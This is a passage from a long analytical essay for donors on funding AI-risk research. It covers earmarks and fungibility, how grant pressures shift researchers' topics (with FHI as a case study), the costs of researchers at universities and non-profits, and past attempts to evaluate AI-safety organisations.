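An earmark is more likely to change what an institute spends money on if it pays for a new post that would not otherwise exist than if it supports a subject the institute already funds. If the institute would have spent nothing on a post in AI and law, every dollar earmarked for that post adds to spending on it. But the donor should also ask about the institute's other AI posts, because if it creates the new post and then leaves its next AI vacancy empty, it will have as many AI researchers as it would have had without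 the gift.

An earmarked post of the kind Shulman suggested is also easier to track, which helps a donor estimate r and q, but it doesn't help much with fungibility. To judge that, the donor needs to know how many AI researchers the institute paid from free money before the gift and how many it pays two years later.

At an independent non-profit that works almost entirely on AI risk, an earmark for AI risk hardly matters. If a charity spends 95% of its money on AI and keeps that split after a $100,000 gift, its spending on other things rises by only $5,000. A narrower earmark can still matter, for instance to a MIRI donor who wanted to pay only for technical research.

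### What earmarks cost

An earmark does little harm beyond some extra bookkeeping if the organisation would have spent at least that much on the same work anyway. Otherwise, it makes the organisation do something it would not have chosen, which is a mistake if its managers know better than the donor what it needs.

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave donors a rough order of priorities for FHI's free money in 2013:

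1. A reserve fund, to keep important researchers between grants.
2. Projects that are hard to fund in other ways, such as thesis prizes, public outreach and a summer school for talented young people.
3. Core staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh had recently been manager, fundraiser, press officer and conference organiser as well as a researcher, and Bostrom was doing administration that an assistant could have handled.
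4. A research assistant for the senior researchers. FHI had hired one for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought it had worked well.
5. New researchers, or freeing existing ones from work they did only to satisfy a funder.

New researchers came last even though FHI always seemed to know of at least one person it would have loved to hire. This order makes sense because academic grants normally paid for researchers but covered only a bare minimum of administration, so a gift for a researcher was more likely to replace a grant. The reserve could even attract grants, because FHI could promise some of it towards a conference or visitor programme in an application, which apparently impressed reviewers.

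The list calls for some caution, because Ó hÉigeartaigh ran FHI's operations and may have seen operational needs more clearly than other needs. He also said the order changed constantly with FHI's situation and the people available. But he knew where the shortages were, and a donor who insisted on a new postdoc would have been overruling him.

Whether earmarking is worth doing depends on how much of the institute's other work is relevant to AI risk. Suppose an unrestricted gift, spent on the institute's top priorities, produces 30% more research per dollar than an extra researcher would, and 90% of the extra researcher's work would be relevant. If only 60% of the research from the unrestricted gift is relevant, it produces 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 units of relevant research, compared with 0.9 for the same amount earmarked, so earmarking is better. If 75% is relevant, the unrestricted gift produces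 0.98 units and is better. The two are equal at about 69%.

Evidence from other charities only weakly supports the view that restrictions do damage. ChiaKo Hung and Jessica Berrett found that American arts charities with more restricted money produced less between 2011 and 2018, according to The NonProfit Times. Most of the effect came from permanent restrictions, and arts charities with large endowments may differ from the others in many ways. But in *No Strings Attached*, Finley, Hall and colleagues found that endowments set up by a charity's own board, which donors haven't restricted, don't lead to different spending.

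Walsh also found no sign that restrictions had left charities with too little money for overhead, since Scott's recipients kept the same share of indirect costs after receiving unrestricted money. They raised pay by about 9% for the highest-paid employee and 5.8% for non-senior staff, while the number of employees grew by only 2.9%. Higher pay may help a charity keep good people, particularly in a field where AI companies compete for them. But if a donor wants more researchers, part of an unrestricted gift may instead go to higher pay for existing ones.

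Permanent restrictions suit AI risk badly because only a small share of the gift can be spent each year. Brown University aims to spend no more than about 5% of an endowment each year on average, and takes 20% of that for administration, computing and libraries. On those terms, a $1 million endowment for AI-safety research would provide about $40,000 a year, less than half the cost of a researcher at $100,000. A donor who expects the important decisions about AI to come within a decade should give money the institute can spend now.

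### From a free gift to a tight restriction

A donor can choose how much freedom to leave the organisation.

| Form of gift | Best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | The donor trusts the managers, or the organisation does little except AI-risk research | It may pay for other subjects or for higher salaries |
| Unrestricted, with a stated preference | The managers will say honestly what they would do with the money | Nobody can enforce it |
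| Restricted to a subject | The organisation spends little of its free money on that subject | The organisation can easily offset it |
| Restricted to a new post | A good candidate exists and nobody else will pay | The organisation may make one fewer hire elsewhere |
| Restricted to a named person | That person would otherwise leave the field | Another funder might have stepped in, and the person may leave anyway |

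A donor who wants to support a particular university institute needs to name it in the gift, because money given to the university without restriction may go to any department. Letting the institute's director decide everything else keeps most of the benefits of an unrestricted gift.

A large donor can limit fungibility by attaching a condition to the gift. In the earlier example, the donor could give the $100,000 on condition that the institute keeps spending $400,000 of its own free money on AI. If the institute keeps that promise, AI spending rises to $500,000. The condition works best for a year or two. After that, the institute might have wanted to spend $600,000 on AI even without the gift, so keeping the promise would no longer show that the gift increased AI spending.

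Small donors have less choice. UC Berkeley's *Policy on Philanthropic Gift Fund Minima* (2017) sets a $25,000 minimum for a new fund that the university can spend immediately, so someone with $10,000 would have to add to an existing fund, find other donors to join, or use an outside charity that hires and buys for academics. If a research group has asked its university for a $10,000 server and been refused, a gift earmarked for that server would change what the group buys, because it would otherwise have spent nothing on one.

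## How funding pressures pull researchers toward less relevant work

A donor can earmark only their own gift for AI risk. The rest of a university institute's money may come from funders who want research on something else, and the university has its own standards for good work. Researchers can have less time for relevant questions because they must deliver specified work to funders, write proposals to fit what funders have asked for, and spend working hours applying for money. They can also lose time for these questions because appointment panels and journals favour established disciplines.

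An unrestricted donation can free a researcher from a funder's demands and spare them a round of grant applications, but it doesn't change who sits on the appointment panel.

### Enhancement ethics and insurance at FHI

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of enhancing human abilities. FHI and a neighbouring Oxford centre worked on cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that might improve memory. According to Sandberg, FHI tried to produce the "deliverables" it owed while protecting some time for the questions its staff found most interesting. The ethics of enhancement was still a major focus for the first few years. FHI did not begin winding this work down until around 2010, when AI and global catastrophes had come to seem more important.

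The EU grant was probably not the only reason FHI studied human enhancement. FHI's researchers had also chosen it themselves as one of their main interests, and Sandberg kept studying the ethics of neuroscience after the institute's focus had moved elsewhere. If a donor had replaced the EU's money in 2007, FHI would probably still have done some research on enhancement, but less of it.

The funder's influence is clearer in FHI's work for the insurer Amlin, which paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. Insurers rely on the same few imperfect catastrophe models, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could endanger the whole industry at once. In 2015, the collaboration produced a way to score that risk. Sandberg considers the work useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but not a natural fit. FHI later handed it over to a project with another Oxford institute.

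Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager, explained in 2013 that one grant had ended and an application for a follow-on grant had failed. FHI therefore depended heavily on Amlin's money to keep key researchers and core staff.

### Proposals, panels and applications

FHI chose to study enhancement and insurance when it had few other ways to pay its staff. As Sandberg points out, academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline, and FHI began with none of these. A proposal about human extinction would have puzzled many reviewers, but medical ethicists could review one about memory drugs. Some academic grants were much closer to FHI's own agenda, such as the €2 million the European Research Council later gave it to study how to make decisions under radical uncertainty.

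The university's standards also affected whom FHI could hire. Early staff felt a strong need to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. New researchers had to be able to do the same and to satisfy appointment panels that included members of other faculties. Such a panel may prefer a candidate with several articles in good ethics journals to one with original ideas about AI. The effect can outlast a grant, because the person hired may stay for years, and it would not appear in any contract or budget.

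Grant applications also took time. Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's main grant writer on top of several other jobs, which spared the researchers some of this work. Most institutes don't have someone like that, so their researchers write their own proposals.

### Where FHI's money came from

In 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that about 80% of FHI's income came from academic and industry grants and about 20% from philanthropists. One researcher, whose salary came from a donation, could spend all his time on the existential-risk questions that he or Bostrom thought most important. Several others had to spend part of their time on less relevant work to satisfy a funder.

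Sandberg gives a similar breakdown for 2005 to 2016: 60% from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The amounts he lists don't include the EU's money for ENHANCE, so the share from grants was probably a little higher.

It doesn't follow that 80% of the research was irrelevant. The Martin School's money originally came from James Martin, who took a special interest in FHI, and the School wanted FHI to look for long-term, overarching issues. One of its programmes led to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's famous estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs, which a donor worried about extinction might not count as relevant. But it also brought in Vincent Müller, who deserves much of the credit for FHI's AI conferences.

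If, for example, 60% of grant-funded research and 95% of donation-funded research was relevant, then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 67%, of the institute's research would have been relevant. Someone who counted only the donation-funded research as relevant would have estimated 20%.

### How much grants change what scientists study

FHI was an unusual institute, so it helps to see how other scientists respond to funders. For *The Art of Getting Funded*, Laudel interviewed 45 experimental physicists in Germany and 21 in Australia. As university budgets shrank, they chose outside funders strategically and adapted their research, which affected its quality and originality. Top scientists adapted differently from the rest. Laudel thinks the findings apply to other resource-intensive fields that have come to depend on outside grants. That describes alignment researchers who run large experiments better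 than philosophers.

In *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel (2016) reviewed the wider literature and found that researchers believed reviewers preferred mainstream, low-risk work. Researchers moved toward such work and toward applied topics. Grants also made it harder to change subject, because reviewers favour applicants who already have expertise in the proposed topic. Scientists who wanted to start something new had to "bootleg" money from an existing grant. In *Risky Business*, Musser (2026) gives an example of the kind of career this encourages. In 2003 a prospective adviser told Brandon Ogbunu, then choosing a graduate school, to pick a family of viruses, work on it, pick a related family, and then apply for money to start a lab.

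Most of this evidence is scientists' own accounts of their choices. Gläser and Laudel conclude that researchers still know little about how funding and other forms of control affect the content of science.

For *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen (2022) interviewed ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen. Five worked in an ordinary department and tended to struggle for money. The other five worked in centres with large ten-year grants from a foundation linked to a drug company, and admitted that they owed their good position partly to working in areas that the big funders liked. A funder can therefore change what a university studies without persuading anyone to switch subjects, by giving more to people who already work on the subjects it favours.

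A physicist writing on the blog 4gravitons argues that most scientists work on what they want and find ways to pay for it, so a grant's stated purpose has little influence on what it funds, except for big experiments and very specific grants. This is plausible for theorists, who can fit a second project into the time a grant covers, and FHI tried to do the same with ENHANCE. A tied grant may then buy more relevant research than its title suggests. But by the same reasoning, a professor may spend some of a gift earmarked for AI risk on something else.

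### What scientists would do with free money

In 2020, the fund Fast Grants gave quick grants for COVID-19 research. Its founders later asked recipients about their funding in general and reported the answers in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of the 81 who replied, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing money without constraints. Most said their programmes would become more ambitious (81%) and that they would work outside their usual field (62%), while 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

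The survey is evidence that tied funding holds scientists back from work they prefer. But the respondents were mostly biomedical researchers who had just received flexible money from the people surveying them, so they may have been unusually keen on flexible funding. They also didn't say they would all move toward the same problem.

In the survey, 57% of respondents spent more than a quarter of their working time on applications, so the average across all respondents must have been at least 14%. If a researcher spends a quarter of the year on applications and 60% of the remaining time on relevant questions, the donor gets 45% of a researcher-year of relevant work instead of 60%. However, the recipients ran their own labs or research programmes, and a junior researcher at an institute would probably spend much less time applying.

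### The price of a change of direction

In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers used 453 calls for proposals that the NIH issued between 2006 and 2009 to measure how scientists respond to money for particular subjects. A typical call set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their publications were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

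Myers also estimated how much money it takes to change the direction of scientists' work, based on their decisions about whether to apply for funding. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists were more likely to apply when the NIH offered more money, but that the topic's similarity to their previous work mattered far more. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

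This finding is compatible with the interviews, in which scientists adapt their work to funders. Myers studied biomedical scientists who could mostly apply for other grants. FHI had far fewer alternatives, so a smaller sum could change its research more. The interviews also include small adjustments, such as choosing a safer experiment, which add up over a career.

Donors face the same costs when they try to pull scientists toward AI-risk research. Persuading an established professor of computer vision to work on alignment could be very expensive, and the professor may return to computer vision when the money ends. It is usually cheaper to find someone whose work is already close to alignment, or who hasn't yet chosen a field. However, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and that this may more than make up for the extra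 cost.

Myers knew of no grant that pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratory. A donor to AI safety could fund such a change on a small scale, for instance by paying for a statistician to spend a semester learning the field with no obligation to publish.

### AI-safety research in 2025 and 2026

FHI's early staff wrote for journals where AI risk attracted little interest, but interest has since grown a great deal. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share mainly about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,300. A university researcher can now publish on AI safety at the leading conferences, and so has much less career incentive to choose another subject.

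94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as scores on a standard test. Silva argues that the field wrongly leaves out racism and other harms that people already suffer. A donor who disagrees can still use the figures, which suggest that the pressure now affects researchers' methods more than their broad subject. The count is approximate because the models worked from titles and abstracts, and it includes interpretability and security research that some donors would not consider relevant.

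*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why automated methods are so common. The team surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviewed 17 researchers. They asked what hinders studies that collect data from people, such as experiments on how a chatbot affects its users. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while worries about publication and careers scored only about 1 each.

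One researcher interviewed had to give up a $300,000 study after losing a major grant, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Given that difference, a researcher who needs results within a year will usually choose computational work. Advisers also influence what researchers work on. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn" important topics into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

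Most respondents came through one conference, and the sample presumably missed people who had left the field for lack of funding. Still, the findings suggest that a group's methods can lower its relevance share as much as its choice of subject can. A group that tests models only on other models may produce little of use to a donor who wants to know whether AI systems can manipulate people, even if every paper it writes is about AI safety.

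### Whether tied money is worth taking

Ó hÉigeartaigh defended the Amlin project by arguing that the insurer would not otherwise have given the money to AI-risk research. He preferred taking money from companies that sponsor rugby teams to taking it from other groups in the field. The money also paid for two new support staff, including an assistant for Bostrom. He expected FHI to do more research on existential risk overall, even after allowing for the time that staff spent on insurance. He also argued that good work on a mainstream subject would lend credibility to the institute's more speculative research.

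The argument about extra money is strong. At FHI's later cost of £77,000 per researcher-year, £0.9 million would pay for nearly 12 researcher-years. If only a quarter of that time was relevant, FHI gained about three relevant researcher-years without using AI-risk donors' money. The gain would disappear if the project also took three years of senior researchers' time away from AI risk.

The credibility gained from such work is harder to assess. FHI's insurance work seems to have done much less for its reputation than Bostrom's bestseller on AI, so a donor can reasonably treat credibility as a small bonus.

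Suppose a researcher costs $100,000 a year and spends half their time on relevant questions under a tied grant. A donor could replace the grant so that the researcher works on relevant questions full time. Or the institute could keep the grant and use the donation to hire a second person.

| What the donor pays for | Cost | Relevant years gained | Cost per relevant year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the tied grant | $100,000 | 0.5 | $200,000 |
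| A new researcher who is 90% relevant | $100,000 | 0.9 | $111,000 |
| A new researcher with an even chance of being 90% relevant or not relevant at all | $100,000 | 0.45 | $222,000 |
| Half the researcher's time, if someone else can do the funder's work | $50,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 |

Hiring is much better if the institute already knows a suitable candidate. Replacing the grant costs more because the donor pays for a whole year but gains only half a year of relevant work, since the other funder was already paying for the relevant half.

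The advantage of hiring disappears if new hires often don't work out. If one in two succeeds, as Shulman guessed for FHI, replacing a proven researcher's grant is slightly cheaper. Replacing the grant is also better if the existing researcher's work is worth more than 1.8 times as much as the new hire's, which could easily have been true of Bostrom. It may be the only option at an institute that can't hire, as FHI couldn't for most of its last four years.

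The cheapest option is to pay for only the half of the researcher's time that the funder is using. The institute can then use the freed grant money to hire someone else to do the funder's work. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to do this with Amlin as the project developed, so that some of his colleagues could return to existential risk full time. This arrangement works only if the funder accepts a substitute, and a funder that chose the project because of a well-known researcher may refuse.

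Applying for tied money also takes time. Suppose a researcher spends two months on an application instead of on relevant work, and a successful application pays a colleague for three years of work that is 50% relevant. Each success then brings the equivalent of 18 months of relevant work, so applying is worthwhile only if more than one application in nine succeeds. If the funded work is wholly relevant, each success brings 36 months, and the threshold falls to one in eighteen. At the Alignment Project's success rate of about one in thirteen, applying is worthwhile for a grant that funds alignment research but not for one that funds work half as relevant.

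The claim that academic grants don't take money from other AI-risk groups was also more convincing in 2013 than it is now. An insurer's money came from outside the field, but a university group that wins a grant from the Alignment Project or Schmidt Sciences may be taking money that would otherwise have gone to another safety group. The more closely a grant matches the research an AI-risk donor wants, the more likely the funder would otherwise have funded similar research elsewhere.

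### What pulls independent non-profits off course

An independent non-profit has to please its funders, who may be very few, rather than an appointment panel or a philosophy journal. Ought, a non-profit working on AI alignment, was getting almost all its money from two sources in 2019, according to *Long term future fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). The Long-Term Future Fund supported it partly to help it find other funders. An earlier, smaller grant was meant partly to present Ought as an example of the kind of organisation the fund would probably support in future.

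That is a sensible way for a small fund to attract applicants, and it influences the field without imposing conditions. Founders look at recent grants and propose something similar. Coefficient Giving's influence must be far greater, since some groups could not exist without its funding. If it prefers one kind of research, more groups doing that research will start and survive, so it doesn't have to change the minds of established scientists, which Myers found expensive.

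This causes no loss of relevance for a donor who shares Coefficient's priorities. A donor who thinks Coefficient neglects a subject should look for groups that kept working on that subject when it had little funding, because their relevance share is less likely to fall when a large funder's interests change.

The need for publicity also influences what non-profits do. A charity with thousands of small donors has to keep their attention, and a frightening demonstration attracts more of it than a careful proof that some method fails. The need to build a reputation can have a similar effect, as it did on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research plans for 2025. FHI faced a similar need to write papers that other academics would recognise. Some donors may want publicity, but those paying for research should not count a media campaign as research.

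Dependence on AI companies may be the hardest of these pressures to avoid. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers. Universities find it increasingly hard to examine the companies' models or reproduce their results. Non-profits have the same problem. METR can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the developer can decide how much time and access to allow.

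Even without any threat from the company, a group that hopes to test next year's model has a reason to choose questions the company finds useful and to word its criticism gently. Some of the researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed worried about relying on the companies' own evidence. A policy manager at a non-profit pointed out that companies have a commercial interest in making their models look robust. Outside testers are supposed to correct for this, but they can do so only if they can do without the company's goodwill.

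There is little direct evidence on how much company ties change AI-safety research. Outside AI safety, a survey of German scientists found that those who worked more with industry were more likely to consider commercial factors when choosing a topic (Blandinières and Pellens, 2021, *Scientist's industry engagement and the research agenda*). This doesn't prove that the companies changed them, because scientists with commercial interests may seek out companies.

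A donor can include these pressures in r, the relevance share. Suppose a charity spends 95% of its research time on AI risk, but 30% of that time goes to tests that a company requested, which the donor values half as much as the other work. The relevance share is then 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 81%. That is well above the 67% in the earlier example for FHI, but a donor judging by the charity's name and mission would have estimated close to 100%.

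### Signs of drift that a donor can check

Publications are the best place to start, because most papers name the grants that paid for them. Suppose an institute published 20 papers in three years. Eight of them acknowledge tied grants, and two of those eight are relevant. Of the other 12, nine are relevant. The relevance share is 25% with tied money and 75% without it, which suggests that the funders' conditions are the main problem and that an unrestricted gift would help. Bostrom believed this about FHI in 2011. If the two shares were roughly equal, that would suggest the main problem is the researchers' own interests.

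The comparison is rough with only 20 papers. A researcher may also acknowledge a tied grant on a relevant paper because the grant paid their salary while they worked on the paper in their spare hours. And papers can appear two years or more after the work began, so they are poor evidence of a recent change.

Job advertisements can reveal funding pressure earlier. An advertisement may require a doctorate in one discipline, articles in that discipline's leading journals, or work on a named grant until it ends. None of these requirements is bad in itself, but if an institute used to advertise for people from any field who wanted to work on AI risk and now sets all three, it has probably come under pressure. The donor can also ask who will sit on the appointment panel and whether the director can overrule it. At a non-profit, the donor can compare the number of vacancies for researchers with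 the number in communications and fundraising.

A list of grants should show each one's subject, size and end date. An institute is most vulnerable when a large grant is about to end and nothing has replaced it, as happened at FHI before the Amlin project. It may then accept work on almost any subject that pays the salaries. A year's bridging money from a donor at that point could prevent several years of less relevant work, though the donor should first check that another funder isn't about to provide it.

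A donor considering a non-profit can ask what share of its income comes from its largest funder, and whether it tends to start new programmes soon after that funder announces a new interest. The donor can also ask whether the non-profit receives anything from AI companies, such as money, free computing or early access to models. If a company can review results before publication, the donor can ask whether the company can also delay or block them, and whether it ever has.

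The donor can also use the question from the Fast Grants survey and ask researchers what they would change if they could spend their existing money on anything. If someone studying insurance would switch to AI risk, an unrestricted gift may achieve a lot. If they would switch to the ethics of sport, it would be better to earmark the gift or give it to someone else.

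## What a year of research costs and produces in each setting

The formula's two remaining terms are c, the direct cost of a researcher-year, and q, the weight for the researcher's quality. In 2026 a postdoc in California costs about $100,000 a year before overhead. A researcher at one of the best-paying non-profits costs three to six times as much. The higher cost is worth paying only if that researcher does several times as much useful work, and attempts to measure this are much less precise than the pay scales.

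### Students, postdocs and professors

The University of California employs graduate researchers for at most 20 hours a week. From October 2026 it pays them between $3,174 and $4,480 a month for that half-time work, or about $38,000 to $54,000 a year, according to UCOP's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale*. Tuition, fees and health insurance add $38,500 in an example from the Irvine campus in the University of California's *Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation* (2026), including $15,100 in extra tuition for students from outside the state. A doctoral student from California on the lowest rate therefore costs about $61,000 a year, and one from outside the state on the highest rate costs about $92,000.

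The university's own total for the Irvine student was $102,943, which included childcare and health insurance for dependants. The university published the example during pay negotiations with a union, so it had a reason to choose an expensive one.

Other places are cheaper. The engineering school of the University of Alabama at Birmingham budgets $50,588 for a doctoral student and $71,233 for a postdoc with benefits (*Proposal Budget Resources*, 2026). In Britain, the main public research funder, UKRI, lists a minimum stipend of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238 for 2026–27 (*Guidance for training grant holders*), which comes to about £27,000 before equipment or travel.

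Higher tuition charges can also offset part of what a donor saves by negotiating a low overhead rate. From 2026–27, Stanford will pay 75% of a research assistant's tuition if the grant carries full overhead, but only 40% if it doesn't, according to Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026). Stanford's figures imply tuition of about $42,500 for a typical assistant, so the grant pays $10,600 with full overhead and $25,500 without it. Suppose the student's stipend is $50,000 and full overhead is 60%, charged on the stipend but not on tuition. A donor who instead pays 10% on both saves about $7,600 a year. If Stanford covered 75% of tuition in both cases, the donor would save $23,900.

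A student's year is also hard to compare with anyone else's. If a donor counts only the 20 paid hours a week, a full-time year of a California student's research costs $123,000 to $185,000, which is more than a postdoc's year. But students usually spend the rest of their time on their theses, which are often part of the same project. If the student works 35 hours a week in total, a full-time year costs $70,000 to $105,000.

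The cost of a postdoc's research is simpler to estimate, because research is most of their job. UCSF's *Pay and Benefits* lists the University of California's minimum salaries from October 2026 as $71,491 for a new postdoc, rising to $85,736 for one in their sixth year. Stanford University adds 27.4% to postdocs' salaries for benefits. At that rate, a University of California postdoc on the minimum salary would cost about $91,000 to $109,000 a year.

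American universities normally pay professors for nine months of the year, and grants often pay for a month or two in the summer. If a professor earns $225,000 for the nine months, a summer month costs $25,000, or about $33,000 after adding Stanford's 32.4% charge for faculty benefits. That is expensive for a month's work, but the professor may also spend part of the nine months on the same project at the university's expense.

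### Staff at a non-profit

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, advertised research posts in March 2026 at $250,000 to $450,000 (*Member of Technical Staff, Research*). It offered $286,000 to $503,000 for a post running the tests (*Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*) and $328,000 to $579,000 for a security engineer (*Platform Engineer, Application Security*). An older, undated METR advertisement offered $158,000 to $276,000. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries compete with those of the top AI companies, which explains most of the difference from university pay.

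METR is near the top of the range. Joel Becker's 2023 grant for Rob Long's time came to about $75,000 a year, roughly a postdoc's salary.

| Researcher | Annual cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, University of California | $61,000–$92,000 | Half-time pay, tuition, fees, health insurance |
| Doctoral student, UAB engineering | $51,000 | Stipend, tuition, health insurance |
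| Doctoral student, Britain | £27,000 | Minimum stipend and fee |
| Postdoc, University of California | $91,000–$109,000 | Minimum pay plus 27.4% for benefits |
| Postdoc, UAB engineering | $71,000 | Pay and benefits |
| Researcher, METR | $313,000–$563,000 | Advertised pay plus an assumed 25% for benefits |
| Security engineer, METR | $410,000–$724,000 | Advertised pay plus an assumed 25% for benefits |

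Tax filings are a poor substitute for these figures. ProPublica reports that about half of METR's spending in 2024 went on salaries, which suggests that an average employee cost about twice their pay. Only a quarter of the $2.9 million Redwood Research spent that year went on salaries, according to ProPublica, but Redwood also gave away $680,000 in grants and paid some people as contractors, including $105,000 to one for research management. Dividing Redwood's spending by its number of employees would therefore give a cost per researcher that was far too high.

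### Computing

The same filing lists $150,018 for access to OpenAI's models, according to Siviq, a site that reproduces charities' tax returns. That was 5% of Redwood's spending, and equal to 18% of what it spent on pay and benefits.

Universities' spending on computing is harder to find, because a research group may use a shared cluster, free credits from a company or a machine that an earlier grant paid for. The amounts vary widely. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while the Berkeley centre needed outside help to buy a cluster. A donor could reasonably start by assuming $10,000 a year for someone who tests existing models and $100,000 for someone who trains them, then replace both guesses with the group's own figures.

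### Costs that somebody else pays

A doctoral student who costs $90,000 a year also needs a supervisor, but the university usually pays the supervisor already. If a professor's total cost is $300,000 a year and they spend 5% of their time on the student, the supervision is worth $15,000 a year. The donor gets it free, but the professor can supervise only a limited number of people. If a gift expands a group from four students to ten, each student may get much less supervision. A non-profit has to pay its senior researchers out of donations, so its budget reflects the cost of supervision more accurately.

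Universities also subsidise tuition, which salary tables don't show. MIT pays part of its research assistants' tuition from central funds. In the 2026 fiscal year it began giving that money to its schools as fixed grants, 4% smaller than the year before, according to its *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026). MIT says professors won't have to contribute more, but if the subsidy keeps shrinking, donors may eventually have to cover more of the tuition.

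A department can support a student by employing them to teach for 20 hours a week. If a donor pays for that student to do research instead, the gift adds about half a researcher-year rather than a full one, because the student was already writing a thesis. The department also has to find another teacher.

When universities are short of money, a gift is more likely to pay for someone who would not otherwise have been hired. In 2025 the number of competitive NIH grants fell by about 22% and new National Science Foundation grants by about 25%, according to the University of California. Some professors can't hire students they would normally have paid from a federal grant. Students have also become more expensive. Stanford's cost per research assistant rose by about 45% between 2016 and 2026, and the University of California's lowest rate for graduate researchers rose by about 63% in three years.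 A donor who promises to cover a student's costs for five years should budget for increases.

### Counting publications in 2011

In 2011 Kaj_Sotala tried to decide where to donate by listing what FHI and the Singularity Institute had produced between 2008 and 2010. FHI reported 22 journal articles, 34 book chapters, three editions of books, 95 talks and about 100 media appearances. The Singularity Institute had 15 papers. Other writers had cited those papers once in total.

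The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had similar resources. The Singularity Institute took in $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009, and FHI took in about $711,000 in the year to autumn 2009. Each paid two or three researchers for much of the period. Kaj_Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall" but hesitated to draw a conclusion because FHI was less focused on AI.

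If FHI's income was the same in both years of its report, each article or chapter cost roughly $25,000. The Singularity Institute's papers cost at least $70,000 each, even ignoring its 2010 income. FHI therefore produced nearly three times as many publications per dollar, but it loses that lead if all of the Singularity Institute's papers were relevant to AI risk and fewer than 36% of its own publications were. Citation counts don't help much with the comparison, because most citations of FHI's articles were to one on cognitive enhancement, a draft of which had been online since 2006.

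Income is also an unreliable measure of what the work cost. One commenter estimated FHI's budget by doubling its donations, because FHI said donations made up about half of it. The commenter thought FHI had spent only about half of its 2006–07 budget, but said they might have misread the tables.

Most of what the Singularity Institute did in those years never appeared in a journal. Yudkowsky wrote about a million words of online essays, and the LessWrong website had over a million visitors by the end of 2010. Kaj_Sotala mentioned both and thought the essays might matter more than all the papers from both organisations, but couldn't put a number on them, and one reader noted that people won over are harder to count than citations.

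Another commenter pointed out a problem with any comparison of totals. Suppose two organisations each spend $500,000 and achieve the same amount, but one spends half its money on fundraising. Their average results per dollar are equal. But if extra donations go entirely to research, a marginal donation to the one that spends half on fundraising achieves twice as much, because that organisation got the same results with half the research budget.

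The comparison also came too early to include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single book that probably mattered more than the 56 articles and chapters.

### The Larks reviews

A reviewer who writes under the name Larks made a more thorough attempt every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks read a large share of the year's AI safety papers, judged each organisation's output, and compared it with the organisation's budget. The reviews relied mostly on public information, plus a few questions by email. Larks also divided each group's cash and pledges by its planned spending for the next year, to see how urgently it needed money, and was generally unpersuaded by groups that wanted enough to cover much more than 18 months of spending.

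By reading the papers, Larks could judge their relevance and quality, which Kaj_Sotala's counts didn't measure. But this method favoured some kinds of organisation. New groups had produced little to review. Larks left out most outreach, partly because it is hard to measure, and thought that a lot of strategy papers added little. The review also understated the output of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which published so much that Larks could cover only a sample, whereas a group that produced one report got full coverage. FHI couldn't share its accounts in 2021 because Oxford had stopped it from raising money.

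After reviewing dozens of papers, Larks donated that year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, and would probably have chosen BERI next. Many of the groups that did the best research already had enough money for their plans, so the quality of a group's past work did not show whether it could use another donation.

Larks stopped writing the reviews in August 2022. *Larks's Quick takes* (2022) explains that they took too long, that Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest, and that the field's large funders had changed what a small donor could do. If those funders already support a big organisation, a small gift mostly displaces their money. If they have looked at it and declined to fund it, the small donor is probably wrong to disagree. If they have never heard of a group, Larks probably hadn't either.

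Some readers wanted the reviews to continue. One suggested that large funders might now learn the most from them, and another thought their total benefit might be higher than ever. A reader of *Larks's Shortform* had never cared about the donation advice but used the reviews to catch up on papers. Larks's argument still holds for most large organisations, but it is weaker for small ones, where a donor may know a researcher personally and so have information that neither Larks nor Coefficient Giving has.

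### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, commissioned models to compare programmes that bring people into the field. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done today, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work has to be on a subject as relevant as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

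Other work counts for more or less than one. For each person, the modellers multiplied six factors and added up the results over a career of up to 60 years:

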